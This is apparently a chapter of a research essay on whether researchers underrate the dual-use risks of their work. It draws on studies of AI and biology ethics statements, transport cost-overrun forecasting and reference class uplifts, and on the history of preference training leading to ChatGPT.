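In 2021, NeurIPS dropped its compulsory impact statement. Instead, it gave authors a checklist and encouraged them to discuss negative effects. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) found that only 32.9 percent of that year's papers discussed societal impact. Of the 231 discussions they read closely, 36 percent covered benefits as well as, or instead of, the harms the conference had asked about. Only 11 percent proposed a way to reduce a harm, and about 2 percent described one already put into practice.

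That year NeurIPS also had ethics reviewers look at papers that ordinary reviewers had flagged. Liu and colleagues read 96 of the ethics reviews and found that two thirds recommended adding something, often more discussion of a possible harm. This suggests the authors had left out things an independent reader considered important. But these papers had already been flagged, so the share is presumably lower for papers in general.

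*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from a 2024 conference on music information retrieval that offers authors an extra page for ethics. Of 133 papers, 37 used the page. Six of those said only that an ethics board had approved the project, and two others either reported no ethical problem or just described their data. That left 29 papers, or 22 percent of the total, with a real discussion of possible harms.

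Making a statement compulsory doesn't seem to solve this. Barnett and colleagues also examined 50 AI-related papers from a conference on musical instruments that requires an ethics statement. All but one included a statement, though many covered only the items listed in the conference's instructions, such as funding and consent.

Barnett and colleagues found that 13 of the 29 papers with a real discussion mentioned that people could use the work to infringe copyright. They then looked at 25 prominent papers on generating music, and only two mentioned it, even though many of these models learn from large collections of recorded songs. Twenty of the 25 had at least one author from industry, and Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of admitting the problem. The two sets of papers differ in other ways, so this isn't proof, but it is hard to believe that so many people working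 on music generators had never thought about copyright. Researchers can leave a risk out of a risk statement as a legal precaution as well as by oversight.

None of these studies checked whether the predicted harms occurred. They found that authors write more about benefits than harms, and often write very little. This doesn't establish that authors underrate the harms, because a paper with a short, positive statement may be harmless.

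### Biologists and misuse

Biologists have had longer than AI researchers to think about dual-use research. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for rodents added a gene to the mousepox virus and found that the altered virus killed mice immunised against mousepox. Their paper raised the worry that someone could do the same to smallpox. Since then, governments and academies have repeatedly asked biologists to consider how others might misuse their work.

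In *Unmet Expectations*, Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025) asked biologists at one leading American university how often they do so. They contacted 347 people in early 2022 and analysed answers from 127, all of whom work directly with DNA or RNA in living things. To keep the survey short, they randomly assigned most participants to answer questions about only one of three risks: a laboratory accident, deliberate misuse of the lab's materials, or misuse of published information.

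One question was how much harm could come from the participant's lab if people there were careless. Of 91 answers, 71 were "no harm at all" or "a small amount". These answers could well be accurate, because almost all the participants worked at the lower biosafety levels. Only four worked at level 3, which is for agents that can cause serious disease through the air, and none worked at level 4, the highest.

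Participants reported how often they considered the risk in their own lab and how often a typical scientist in their field should consider it.

| Risk | Faculty who met their own standard | Other researchers who met their own standard |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accident | 3 of 6 | 4 of 19 |
| Deliberate misuse | 1 of 7 | 1 of 24 |
| Misuse of published information | 4 of 6 | 4 of 22 |

The table shows that, in total, 17 of 84 people considered the risk as often as they thought a typical scientist should. Among researchers below faculty level, the most common answer for both kinds of misuse was that they never or almost never thought about it.

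This comparison measures attention, and someone can pay little attention to a risk and still judge it correctly. People may also set a high standard in a survey because it sounds responsible. But Greene and colleagues found other reasons to doubt the low estimates of harm. Only 7 percent of participants had received any training on the misuse of published information, compared with 70 percent for accidents. Most said their labs never or almost never discussed misuse in meetings, and most felt that career pressures discouraged scientists from thinking about it. They conclude that some life scientists may be underestimating the risk of producing dangerous information. The study covered one university, with about 35 people per question, so it can't support a much stronger conclusion.

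They also found that dealing with the risk of information misuse seemed less of a burden at the design stage (an average of 2.39 on a five-point scale) than when writing up (3.29). Researchers who first consider the risk when the paper is nearly finished therefore have more incentive to decide that there is none.

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, report a similar gap between concern and action. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 online survey with 48 complete responses. Of the respondents, 77 percent said dual use was somewhat or very important to their work, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. Asked how they prevented misuse, 31.8 percent said they took no steps, which was the most common answer. People who care about the subject were probably more likely to finish the survey,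 so the field as a whole may pay even less attention.

*Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with 46 people in Switzerland, mostly life scientists. Most of them considered the risk of misuse very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They argued that only one large attack, the anthrax letters of 2001, had involved research, and that a terrorist could find dangerous pathogens in nature without reading the latest papers. They also believed that scientists were best placed to judge the risk. Yet they thought that few of their colleagues were aware of it, except those working with dangerous pathogens or in synthetic biology. These last two views are hard to reconcile, because expert knowledge helps someone evaluate a risk only after they have noticed it.

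### What low counts can show

Journals flag very few manuscripts for security or dual-use concerns. Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, reports that the American Society for Microbiology's journals sent 3 of 16,000 manuscripts (about 1 in 5,300) for extra security review. Nature Publishing Group identified 28 of 74,000 biology submissions (about 1 in 2,600) between 2005 and 2008 as having dual-use potential, and rejected none of them for that reason. The Wellcome Trust, a large medical funder, flagged only two applications between 2009 and early 2014.

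These figures don't prove that scientists underrate the danger of their own work, because journals and funders did the flagging. Rappert calls the figures remarkable, given that the United States had spent billions of dollars more on biodefence research, much of which one would expect to raise concern. But nobody knows how many of the manuscripts were dangerous, so the count can't show whether the journals flagged too many or too few. If 1 in 1,000 were dangerous, Nature Publishing Group received about 74 and missed most of them. If 1 in 10,000 were, it received about seven, and most of the 28 it flagged were false alarms.

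Low counts can still influence later review procedures. In 2007 an American advisory board on biosecurity proposed that lead researchers should be the first to judge whether their own work was of concern. Because earlier reviews had found so little, the board expected few cases and thought the judgement would be quick. If those reviews had missed cases, the board passed the mistake on to the researchers. A lab that introduced self-assessments for safety projects could make the same error by treating a year of "negligible" answers as evidence that the form can be shorter.

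### Which way the error leans in AI safety

The NeurIPS survey shows that researchers are too optimistic about their papers. Researchers who overestimate their influence may also overestimate their work's harmful side effects, because a safety method has to be influential to do much damage. If nobody reads the paper, nobody will use the method to build a more capable model. The survey therefore doesn't show that researchers underestimate side effects.

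For side effects that come from other people's use of a method, it helps to split the forecast in two:

chance of a side effect = chance that others adopt the method × chance that it raises capabilities if they do.

In the invented example below, both authors are much too optimistic about adoption and both underrate what the method would do for capabilities.

| | Others adopt the method | It raises capabilities if adopted | Side effect |
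|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| First author's forecast | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Second author's forecast | 70% | 10% | 7% |

The first author's final answer is too low and the second's is too high. An uplift factor would raise both, making the first more accurate and the second less accurate. A reviewer who saw only the final column couldn't tell that both authors had made the same two mistakes. This is a good reason for a self-assessment to give the two probabilities separately.

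The disagreement stems from different explanations of why authors are overconfident. Authors may believe what they would like to be true, and so expect good reviews and few harmful side effects. Or they may think their work matters more than it does, and so expect good reviews and large effects of every kind. The NeurIPS survey results fit both explanations, because getting a paper accepted is both pleasant and a sign of importance. The explanations make opposite predictions about harmful side effects, which are important but unpleasant.

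Incentives can also push either way, depending on who is reading. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) points out that machine learning authors have strong reasons to overstate their contributions in a crowded field. An author might therefore exaggerate a capability gain to impress a conference reviewer, but has reason to play it down when applying to a safety funder. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers may describe work that mostly advances capabilities as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. They add that people tend to accept anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work, even if it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. They offer this as an observation and don't estimate how often it happens. If they are right, authors with a good reputation in safety will face the fewest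 questions about the side effects of their work.

Lack of attention gives a clearer reason to expect researchers to underrate the risk. If a method could raise capabilities in four ways and its developers think of only two, their estimate leaves out whatever the other two would add, which can only lower it. Researchers can also overlook reasons for a side effect not to happen, such as a rival having already published something better, and this would make their estimate too high. But a researcher who never considers side effects in effect estimates them at zero, and the surveys of biologists and language researchers suggest that this is common.

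Safety researchers may be more attentive to dual-use risk than most. They spend their working lives thinking about how AI could go wrong, and the Swiss scientists who worked with dangerous pathogens were more aware of misuse than their colleagues. But familiarity with one danger doesn't always carry over to another. The American biologists had mostly received training on accidents and hardly any on misuse. A safety researcher could likewise think constantly about deceptive models and rarely about whether their own training method makes models smarter.

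Even a team that considers the dual-use risk of its work can leave a judgement that nobody can score. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced a standard test of how well language models refuse harmful requests and of the automated attacks that try to make them comply. The team filled in an X-Risk Sheet, where they acknowledged that tools for finding a model's weaknesses could conceivably improve general capabilities, but judged that the contribution to safety "currently" outweighed this. Their answer is sensible and more than most papers offer, but like the sheets for Jiminy Cricket and *Neural Cleanse*, it gives no number to check.

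Researchers seem more likely to underrate the dual-use risk of their work than to overrate it, mainly because they leave things out and because funders reward a clean answer. The case for this is much weaker than the case that authors overrate their papers, and it doesn't show how large the error is. The factor of 2.7 from the NeurIPS survey should not be applied to dual-use risk, because it describes a different judgement, about an outcome that authors wanted.

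Measuring the error directly would take many projects. Suppose 20 safety teams each give a 10 percent chance that their method will raise general capabilities by some agreed amount. If they are right, about two of the methods will do so. If the true chance is 20 percent, about four will. But even if every forecast was correct, four or more methods would do so 13 percent of the time, so that result would be only weak evidence that the teams had underrated the risk. With 100 teams and correct forecasts, 20 or more methods would do so only about once in 500 times. To avoid the selection effect described earlier, the sample would also have to include teams whose projects a funder turned down, or at least teams whose projects it approved without looking at the forecast.

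## How infrastructure planners measured and corrected optimistic forecasts

Transport planners have a long record of numerical forecasts with known outcomes, which safety researchers lack. Planners forecast a railway's cost before a government builds it, and anyone who has the final cost years later can compare the two numbers to score the forecast.

Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues published a large comparison of this kind in 2002. It covered 258 roads, railways, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries, with an average cost of $349 million. For each project they took the budget that officials had in front of them when they formally decided to build. The error, as Flyvbjerg defines it, is

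cost overrun (%) = (actual cost / forecast cost − 1) × 100,

with both costs in the prices of the same year, so that inflation doesn't count.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) report in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* that 86 percent of the projects cost more than forecast and that the average overrun was 28 percent. They later enlarged the sample to 806 projects and then to 2,062, and say the original results held up.

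Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, breaks the errors down by project type and gives their spread. The last column of the table below, calculated with the earlier formula for squared error, shows how much of the error is bias.

| Forecast | Average error | Standard deviation | Share of squared error that is bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail cost | +44.7% | 38.4 | 58% |
| Bridge and tunnel cost | +33.8% | 62.4 | 23% |
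| Road cost | +20.4% | 29.9 | 32% |
| Rail passengers | −51.4% | 28.1 | 77% |
| Road traffic | +9.5% | 44.3 | 4% |

On average, rail lines attracted about half the passengers that planners had predicted, and most of that error was bias. Half of road traffic forecasts were wrong by more than 20 percent, but the errors were almost entirely random, so a uniform correction would hardly have helped. Forecasters in one profession can therefore be badly biased about one quantity and merely unreliable about another, which is a reason not to assume that safety researchers are optimistic about everything.

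Correcting a bias can still leave a lot of error. Adjusting every bridge and tunnel forecast for the actual average overrun would have removed only about a quarter of the squared error. The rest came from differences between projects.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge that their sample isn't representative. It includes every project whose data they considered reliable. They argue that overruns are worse than the sample shows, since managers with embarrassing overruns have a reason to keep their records private. That seems likely, but nobody can check it without the missing records.

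### Why were the forecasts low?

Flyvbjerg argues that forecasts are optimistic because planners fool themselves (optimism bias) or other people (strategic misrepresentation). He reaches this conclusion partly by ruling out poor data and crude models. If those were the cause, overestimates should be about as common as underestimates, and the errors should shrink as data and models improve. But he found that costs ran over much more often than under, and that forecasts had become no more accurate in 70 years.

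Some planners have also described misrepresentation firsthand. One told Flyvbjerg's team, "You know that the budget is too low", and explained that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Another told the planning scholar Martin Wachs about repeatedly raising passenger forecasts and lowering cost forecasts for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line opened and the actual figures were known, the politician blamed the staff for a big mistake.

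Peter Love and other critics reject this account. In *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) argue that the evidence for it rests on methodological artifacts, which are patterns produced by how researchers gathered and measured the data. The exchange has been bad-tempered, with one side alleging fake news and the other statistical ineptitude, but the critics' objections are serious.

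One criticism concerns the baseline for measuring overruns. Suppose officials approve a railway at £100 million, sign the contracts at £125 million and finish it at £130 million. The overrun is 30 percent measured from the decision to build, and 4 percent measured from the contracts, as the critics prefer. Both figures are correct, but the first reflects how well informed the officials were when they approved the railway, and the second reflects how well the contractors kept to their price. A funder deciding whether to trust a safety team's application needs the equivalent of the 30 percent figure.

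Another objection is that the result depends on which projects researchers include. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, studied two sets of Australian projects. Of the 51 its staff researched, 65 percent overran and the average overrun was 52 percent. Of the 542 from a consultancy's database, 34 percent overran and the average was 24 percent. Flyvbjerg and colleagues object that the institute removed 56 projects with very large overruns from the second set and assumed no early overrun wherever early cost data were missing. If they describe the method correctly, the second set understates overruns. They also cite one of Love's own studies, in which 95 percent of 58 Australian projects overran even when measured from the contract. The size of the average overrun is therefore disputed, but costs also ran over on average in the critics' data.

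The hardest objection to settle concerns changes in scope, which Love and others think explain most overruns, along with the complexity of large projects. If planners design a tram line with ten stops and the city builds twelve, the line will cost more than forecast even if the planners priced every stop correctly. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that experienced planners know projects grow, so a forecast with no allowance for growth is itself biased.

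This reply could cover almost any cause, including bad weather and difficult geology, unless someone specifies what the planners could have known. If nine of the last ten tram lines gained stops, a planner who allowed for none made an avoidable mistake. The planner may just have been unlucky if a new safety law required the stops after approval, but bad luck is a poor explanation when forecasts err in the same direction for decades.

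Forecasts can also be too low on average without optimism or dishonesty. In a later set of 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was 0 but the average was 42 percent, because a minority of projects went disastrously wrong. An honest forecaster who predicts the median outcome will therefore still see a positive average overrun. That can't explain why 86 percent of transport projects overran, since a median forecast should be too low only half the time. Selection might explain some of it, as in the earlier example of the funder, because governments tend to build the projects that look cheap.

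Better evidence would come from tests on which the explanations disagree.

| Test | Optimism bias | Strategic misrepresentation | Scope change nobody could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners give a confidential estimate as well as the official one | Both are low | The confidential one is higher | Both are low |
| Planners' pay starts to depend on accuracy | Official estimates change little | Official estimates rise | Official estimates change little |
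| Auditors price the original design without later additions | It costs more than forecast | It costs more than forecast | It costs about what planners forecast |

The interviews are a weak version of the first test because they establish that some planners lied, but not how many. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles and found the evidence for optimism bias mixed. Most of the studies presented it as a plausible cause, but some found no sign of it and others found pessimism. One team that found no optimism bias attributed the errors to strategic misrepresentation, but had no evidence for that either. The review is useful for judging between Flyvbjerg's and Love's positions because Chantal Cantarelli has published with Flyvbjerg and her co-author Jeffrey Pinto has published with Love.

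Nobody has worked out how much each cause contributes to the overrun. A planner can still correct a forecast if forecasts for similar projects err in the same direction. But the cause matters again once planners learn that their forecasts will be corrected.

### Reference class forecasting in three steps

The method comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a failure of his own. When he was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, the members privately estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years, and thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

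The expert had all the information needed for a good forecast but didn't use it until someone asked how similar projects had turned out. Reference class forecasting requires forecasters to ask that question. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI developed a procedure for it for the UK Department for Transport in 2004. Local authorities seeking money for transport schemes then had to apply the resulting uplifts to their cost estimates.

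1. **Choose the class.** The planner finds completed projects similar enough to be comparable and numerous enough for statistics. The 2004 guidance used 172 roads, 46 rail projects and 34 bridges and tunnels. Bridges and tunnels went into one class because their overruns looked statistically alike.
2. **Build the distribution.** The planner sorts the projects in the class from the smallest overrun to the largest. Among the roads, 40 percent had overruns of 10 percent or less, and 80 percent had overruns of 32 percent or less.
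3. **Read off the uplift.** The planner decides what chance of overrun is acceptable and finds the matching point in the distribution. For a road with a 20 percent chance of going over budget, the uplift is 32 percent.

In symbols, if *u*ₚ is the overrun that a share *p* of past projects did not exceed, then

budget = base estimate × (1 + *u*ₚ),

and the chance of exceeding the budget is 1 − *p*, as long as the new project resembles the old ones. The base estimate should contain no allowance for risk, or the planner will count the same risk twice.

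The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2 of the Edinburgh Tram. The promoter had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The guidance gave uplifts for rail of 40 percent for an even chance of staying within budget and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. Arup calculated

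£255 million × 1.40 = £357 million and £255 million × 1.57 = £400 million.

By this standard, the promoter's total was more likely than not to be too low. Arup added that its own figures might also be too low, because the uplifts came from projects that had reached the decision to build, while Line 2 was at a much earlier stage.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50 percent level for an investor with many projects, who can use savings on one to pay for overruns on another, and a higher level for an investor with a single project and no spare money. The advice for many projects works only if savings and overruns roughly balance. For the 5,303 IT projects, the median uplift is zero, so a department that used it would add nothing to its budgets and would overspend by about 42 percent overall if its projects were of similar size. Such a department should use the average overrun instead, as later guidance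 recommends for economic appraisals.

A planner may use a smaller uplift only with evidence that the project team estimates costs better than the teams in the reference class did. Believing that this project is different isn't enough, because most of the earlier teams presumably believed the same about theirs.

### What the 2020 update changed

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020) is based on far more data. Oxford Global Projects, a consultancy whose database includes Flyvbjerg's, prepared it for the UK Department for Transport.

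| | Projects in 2004 | Projects in 2020 | Uplift for a 50% chance of overrun, 2004 → 2020 | Uplift for a 20% chance of overrun, 2004 → 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 46 | 355 | 40% → 19% | 57% → 60% |
| Roads | 172 | 977 | 15% → 16% | 32% → 47% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 117 | 23% → 20% | 55% → 62% |

The median overrun for rail fell by half. With the new figures, Arup's budget for Line 2 at even odds of an overrun would have been £303 million instead of £357 million, and the promoter's £320 million would have looked fairly comfortable. The budget with an 80 percent chance of being enough would have risen only from £400 million to £408 million. The earlier class of 46 projects had given a poor estimate of the typical overrun, but its more cautious figure was about right. For roads, the change was in the bad outcomes, where the uplift for a 20 percent chance of overrun rose by 15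 percentage points.

The update also covers delays and benefits that fell short of forecasts. The average rail project took 28 percent longer than planned and carried 25 percent fewer passengers. The 2004 and 2020 figures both apply to the full business case, when officials decide whether to build, but the update adds figures for two earlier stages. For rail, the uplift that leaves a 20 percent chance of overrun is 60 percent at the full business case, 77 percent at the earlier outline business case, and 121 percent at the strategic outline stage, the earliest of the three. With a 121 percent uplift, Line 2 would have needed £564 million.

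The median uplift is the same at all three stages. The consultants had expected it to fall as plans became more detailed, and they suggest that planners anchor on their first figure and adjust it too little. This would matter in any field where people revise their own estimates, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks in the table. For rail, roads, bridges and buildings alike, the more cautious uplift rises by exactly 17 points at the outline stage and 61 at the strategic outline stage. Separate measurements would be unlikely to agree so closely, so the consultants probably applied one common adjustment to every type.

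Choosing the reference class still takes judgement. The consultants had data on 5,294 completed projects from Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, but left them out of the rail class because most were small maintenance and improvement jobs, with a median cost of £650,000. For roads, they compared British projects with the rest of the world. Three of four statistical tests found a significant difference in cost overruns, so they recommended a separate British class. For an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, a road estimated at £100 million needs £137 million according to the British class and £147 million according to the international one. For rail, they had only 18 British projects and considered anything under 20 too few, so they recommended the international class.

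### What happened to the Edinburgh Tram

*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the project team removed most of the tram budget's allowance for optimism over the three years after Arup's review.

In 2005 the team classed the tram as standard civil engineering, a category whose data came from three road projects, although the official guidance classed light rail as non-standard. This gave a starting uplift of 44 percent instead of 66. The team then reduced it to 24 percent, citing progress in managing 237 identified risks. In 2006 it dropped the uplift and relied on its own risk analysis, which produced an allowance of 12 percent and, a year later, 15 percent. The team said the 15 percent allowance gave a 90 percent chance of staying within budget. According to the 2004 rail data, a 90 percent chance required an allowance of 68 percent.

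The 15 percent came from a Monte Carlo simulation. The team listed things that could go wrong, estimated the probability and cost of each, and had a computer simulate thousands of combinations. The result depends on the team's guesses, even though it looks objective, and it includes no cost for problems that nobody listed. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think this analysis probably increased the optimism, because it attached a precise and very high level of confidence to a low number.

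The team defended its decision by arguing that its 90 percent figure was more cautious than the official formula for a project at that stage, which was the average simulated risk plus 6 percent of the risk-adjusted cost. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked this using the team's figures for both phases of the tram, which had a base cost of £528.4 million and an average simulated risk of £38.6 million:

£38.6 million + 0.06 × (£528.4 million + £38.6 million) = £72.6 million.

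The team had allowed £51.6 million.

The tram eventually overran by 52 percent in real terms, which was ordinary for a rail project. The median overrun for rail in the 2004 guidance was 40 percent, and planners should have added 57 percent to their estimate for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget.

The guidance was partly to blame. Its uplift for light rail fell from 66 percent at the earliest stage to 40 percent when planners chose between options, and to 6 percent once the design was well advanced. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that the data didn't support a figure as low as 6 percent. They also say the team's approach to risk was typical of similar projects at the time. Flyvbjerg had an interest in the verdict because he was assessing a departure from a method he had helped design, but readers can check the arithmetic.

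The Edinburgh tram project never adopted a corrected forecast, so it is much better evidence of how an organisation can get rid of a correction than of whether corrected forecasts are accurate. The team changed the reference class, claimed credit for managing risks before anyone knew whether this had worked, and replaced the record of past projects with its own analysis. A safety team could do the same to an upward correction of its dual-use risk estimate, and each step would sound reasonable. Outside reviewers may not catch it. Several organisations reviewed the tram, and when Transport Scotland called the 12 percent allowance optimistic, the promoters replied that their contracts gave the project a different risk profile.

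### How well the method has performed

The most direct test of reference class forecasting comes from Britain, where the government made the method compulsory in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) examined 39 large transport projects that were approved after that change and completed before 2019, and found an average cost overrun of 5 percent. An earlier study for the Treasury had found an average of 38 percent across 50 large public projects.

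The fall from 38 to 5 sounds dramatic, but two things could account for most of it. The first is a change in the kind of project. Of Park's 39 projects, 35 were roads, which have always had smaller overruns, while the Treasury's 50 were a mixture. The other is that Park measured overruns against budgets that included contingency, and a larger budget is harder to exceed. Flyvbjerg's roads overran by 20.4 percent on average. If planners had added the official 15 percent to each of those budgets and changed nothing else, the average overrun would have been

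1.204 / 1.15 − 1 = 4.7 percent.

The 35 roads Park studied overran by an average of 4.66 percent. This may be partly luck, but it suggests that British roads still cost about as much relative to their planners' base estimates as before, while budgets became more realistic, which is what the method is meant to achieve. The result doesn't show that planners became less optimistic or that builders controlled costs better.

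The department's projects also stayed within budget about as often as intended. It aimed for a 50 percent chance, and 24 of the 39 projects, or 62 percent, stayed within budget. If the true chance were 50 percent, a result at least that good would happen about one time in ten. Park compared these with 68 American projects whose planners had used Monte Carlo simulation and aimed for a 70 percent chance. Only 53 percent of those stayed within budget. The two countries differ in other ways, though, and when Park adjusted the British budgets to the same 70 percent target and compared only roads, the difference in average overrun was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

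Some corrected forecasts were still badly wrong. The worst of Park's British projects overran by 176 percent, far more than any uplift a government would normally approve. Park also had to leave out cancelled projects, which probably included some of the worst. Kahneman's expert would have given a similarly misleading answer by leaving out the 40 percent of teams that never finished.

Most other tests apply the method to past projects and check whether it would have produced a better forecast. Cantarelli and colleagues found the results generally favourable. Bayram and Al-Jibouri found that the method improved cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey, especially before the design work, but ordinary regression did better after the design was complete. Batselier and Vanhoucke found that the method beat Monte Carlo simulation on a construction project, but only when the reference class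 was similar enough to the project. These limits make sense because an outside view is most useful when planners know little about the details of their own project.

The unfavourable results have different causes. Fridgeirsson studied 110 transport projects in Iceland and saw no pressing need for reference class forecasting, since the road authority's forecasts were already fairly accurate. Themsen followed a large Danish public project over several years and found that the method did not improve its cost estimates. Themsen's explanation is that the people who applied the correction had the same interests and faced the same political pressures as those who made the original estimate.

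Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan found that if the World Bank had used the method on 57 hydropower projects, it would have stopped some dams that lost money but also some that were worth building, and the portfolio would have performed no better overall. Every uplift has this drawback, including one on dual-use risk, so forecasts can become more accurate on average without improving the decisions based on them.

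Some studies combine the outside view with information about the specific project, for instance by starting with a forecast from the reference class and updating it as details emerge. Cantarelli and colleagues consider these hybrids promising, but most tests have used few projects or simulated data.

### When planners know the correction is coming

An uplift adds money to the budget, and people may spend it. Flyvbjerg quotes a construction industry saying that reserves "will be spent simply because they are there". A contractor who knows of an extra £100 million has less reason to argue over every invoice, and a city council may decide it can afford nicer stations.

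In Park's figures, the median British project finished about 5 percent under budget, and one finished 58 percent under, so planners don't always spend everything they have. But nobody knows what those projects would have cost with smaller budgets. Cantarelli and colleagues list this as an open question and call for studies that follow projects after the uplift. Flyvbjerg recommends tight contracts, and he and others have proposed making the reserve harder for the project team to draw on.

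The amount added to a budget can also be hard to accept. In 2004, a rail promoter who wanted a 90 percent chance of staying within budget had to ask for 68 percent more money. Cantarelli and colleagues worry that politicians will settle for 20 or 30 percent instead, which could be too little to cover a serious overrun but enough to encourage waste.

Planners may also lower their original estimates to cancel out the uplift. Suppose a planner honestly expects a railway to cost £100 million and knows that the ministry will add 57 percent. The planner can submit £64 million and get a budget of £100 million. If the railway does cost £100 million, it will be recorded as a 57 percent overrun on the submitted estimate. Once the project is added to the reference class, it will look like evidence that planners are still optimistic and that the uplift should stay at 57 percent. If the planner was also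 optimistic, the recorded overrun will be larger, and so will the next uplift.

Several studies in the review warn of this kind of manipulation, though it is not clear how common it is. The risk depends on the cause of the original error. Planners who shade their forecasts to win funding have a strong reason to work around a correction, while those who are honestly optimistic have none and may welcome it. Flyvbjerg therefore expects the method to achieve little by itself where misrepresentation is the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it should work against both kinds of error, provided that an independent agency does the checking. Their views differ less than they seem to, since Flyvbjerg also wants independent review, along with penalties for people who repeatedly produce misleading forecasts. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend that one team make the estimate and another apply the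 uplift.

Safety researchers could respond in the same way. A team that believes its project has a 10 percent chance of a harmful side effect, and knows that a funder doubles every estimate, can submit 5 percent. Scoring the team on the number it submitted would discourage this only slightly. If 10 percent is right, submitting 5 percent worsens the team's expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.0925, a small loss compared with the benefit of a grant.

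## Building a comparison set from past safety projects

To take an outside view of a new safety project, someone first has to collect past projects, find out what the researchers expected, and work out how each project affected AI capabilities. The last step is by far the hardest.

### Why research is harder to score than construction

Unlike the final cost of a bridge, a paper's effect on AI progress isn't recorded in anyone's accounts, and it may take years to appear. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained game-playing agents and simulated robots on human feedback. ChatGPT, which used the same technique, came out more than five years later, so anyone who scored the paper in 2019 would have missed its largest effect.

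Other people's work also contributes to the effect. ChatGPT used preference training, but it also needed a large language model to train. If the lack of either one would have made it fail, each was responsible for all of its success, and the two shares add up to 200 percent. Shares of credit, unlike shares of a construction project's cost, can therefore total more than 100 percent.

The biggest difference is in the comparison. A cost overrun is the gap between two recorded numbers, the forecast and the bill. A capability externality is the gap between what happened and what would have happened without the paper, which nobody can observe. If another team would have published the same method later, then roughly

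effect of the paper = gain from the method × how much sooner it arrived.

When a paper introduces a method that makes training 20 percent cheaper, its effect depends on how much later a rival would have found the method. A two-month lead gives the field two months of cheaper training, and a three-year lead gives it 18 times as much. The formula treats this head start as temporary, so its figure is too low if cheaper training also speeds up the next discovery, because part of the effect then lasts.

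Each entry in a comparison set should record separately whether the project produced a capability gain and how long the gain would have taken without it. Researchers can often use papers, code and accounts from the people involved to establish whether there was a gain, but their estimate of the delay is always partly a guess.

### Training on human preferences

Preference training has the best-documented history. In the 2017 experiments, people watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the one with the better behaviour. A reward model learned to predict their choices. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips, then

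probability that a person prefers clip 1 = *e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

People should prefer a clip that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time. The agent then practised whatever earned a high predicted reward. With about an hour of human feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to specify in a formula.

In the paper's introduction, Christiano and colleagues wrote that telling AI systems what we really want would be a significant step towards addressing worries about misaligned goals. They also wrote that removing the need for a well-specified goal would greatly expand the possible impact of this kind of training and could extend the reach of machine learning. They clearly expected this capability gain, but they described it as an advantage and didn't quantify it, so nobody can score the forecast.

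Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, describes what followed in *What just happened?* (2026). OpenAI's researchers moved from toy environments to language models and eventually built InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Another OpenAI project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. Its leader, John Schulman, argued that a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. A researcher who was around the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". According to Ngo, ChatGPT reused much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT.

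Similarly, DeepMind researchers presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human preferences, as alignment work, and it became important for developing Gemini. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, had expected this training method to fail, but he later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

The safety research is therefore strongly linked to the products through shared code, shared techniques and some of the same people. It is less clear how much preference training in particular contributed to the products. Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it to imitate good conversations. Ngo disagrees, and points out that OpenAI's raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model more than 100 times as large. He also mentions Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had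 no preference training and produced some unhinged replies.

Neither example is conclusive. Ngo assumes that the larger model in OpenAI's comparison had already been trained on written examples. If it was plain GPT-3, some of the improvement could have come from InstructGPT's own training on written examples. The smaller model had also been trained to please raters, as the researcher Beth Barnes pointed out to Ngo, so it may have been better at that than at anything else. Bing was a single product, and Microsoft could have made other mistakes.

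Another team might also have developed the method before long. Christiano and colleagues cite many earlier papers on learning from human ratings, going back to 2011, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as two of those papers. Their main contribution was to make that approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

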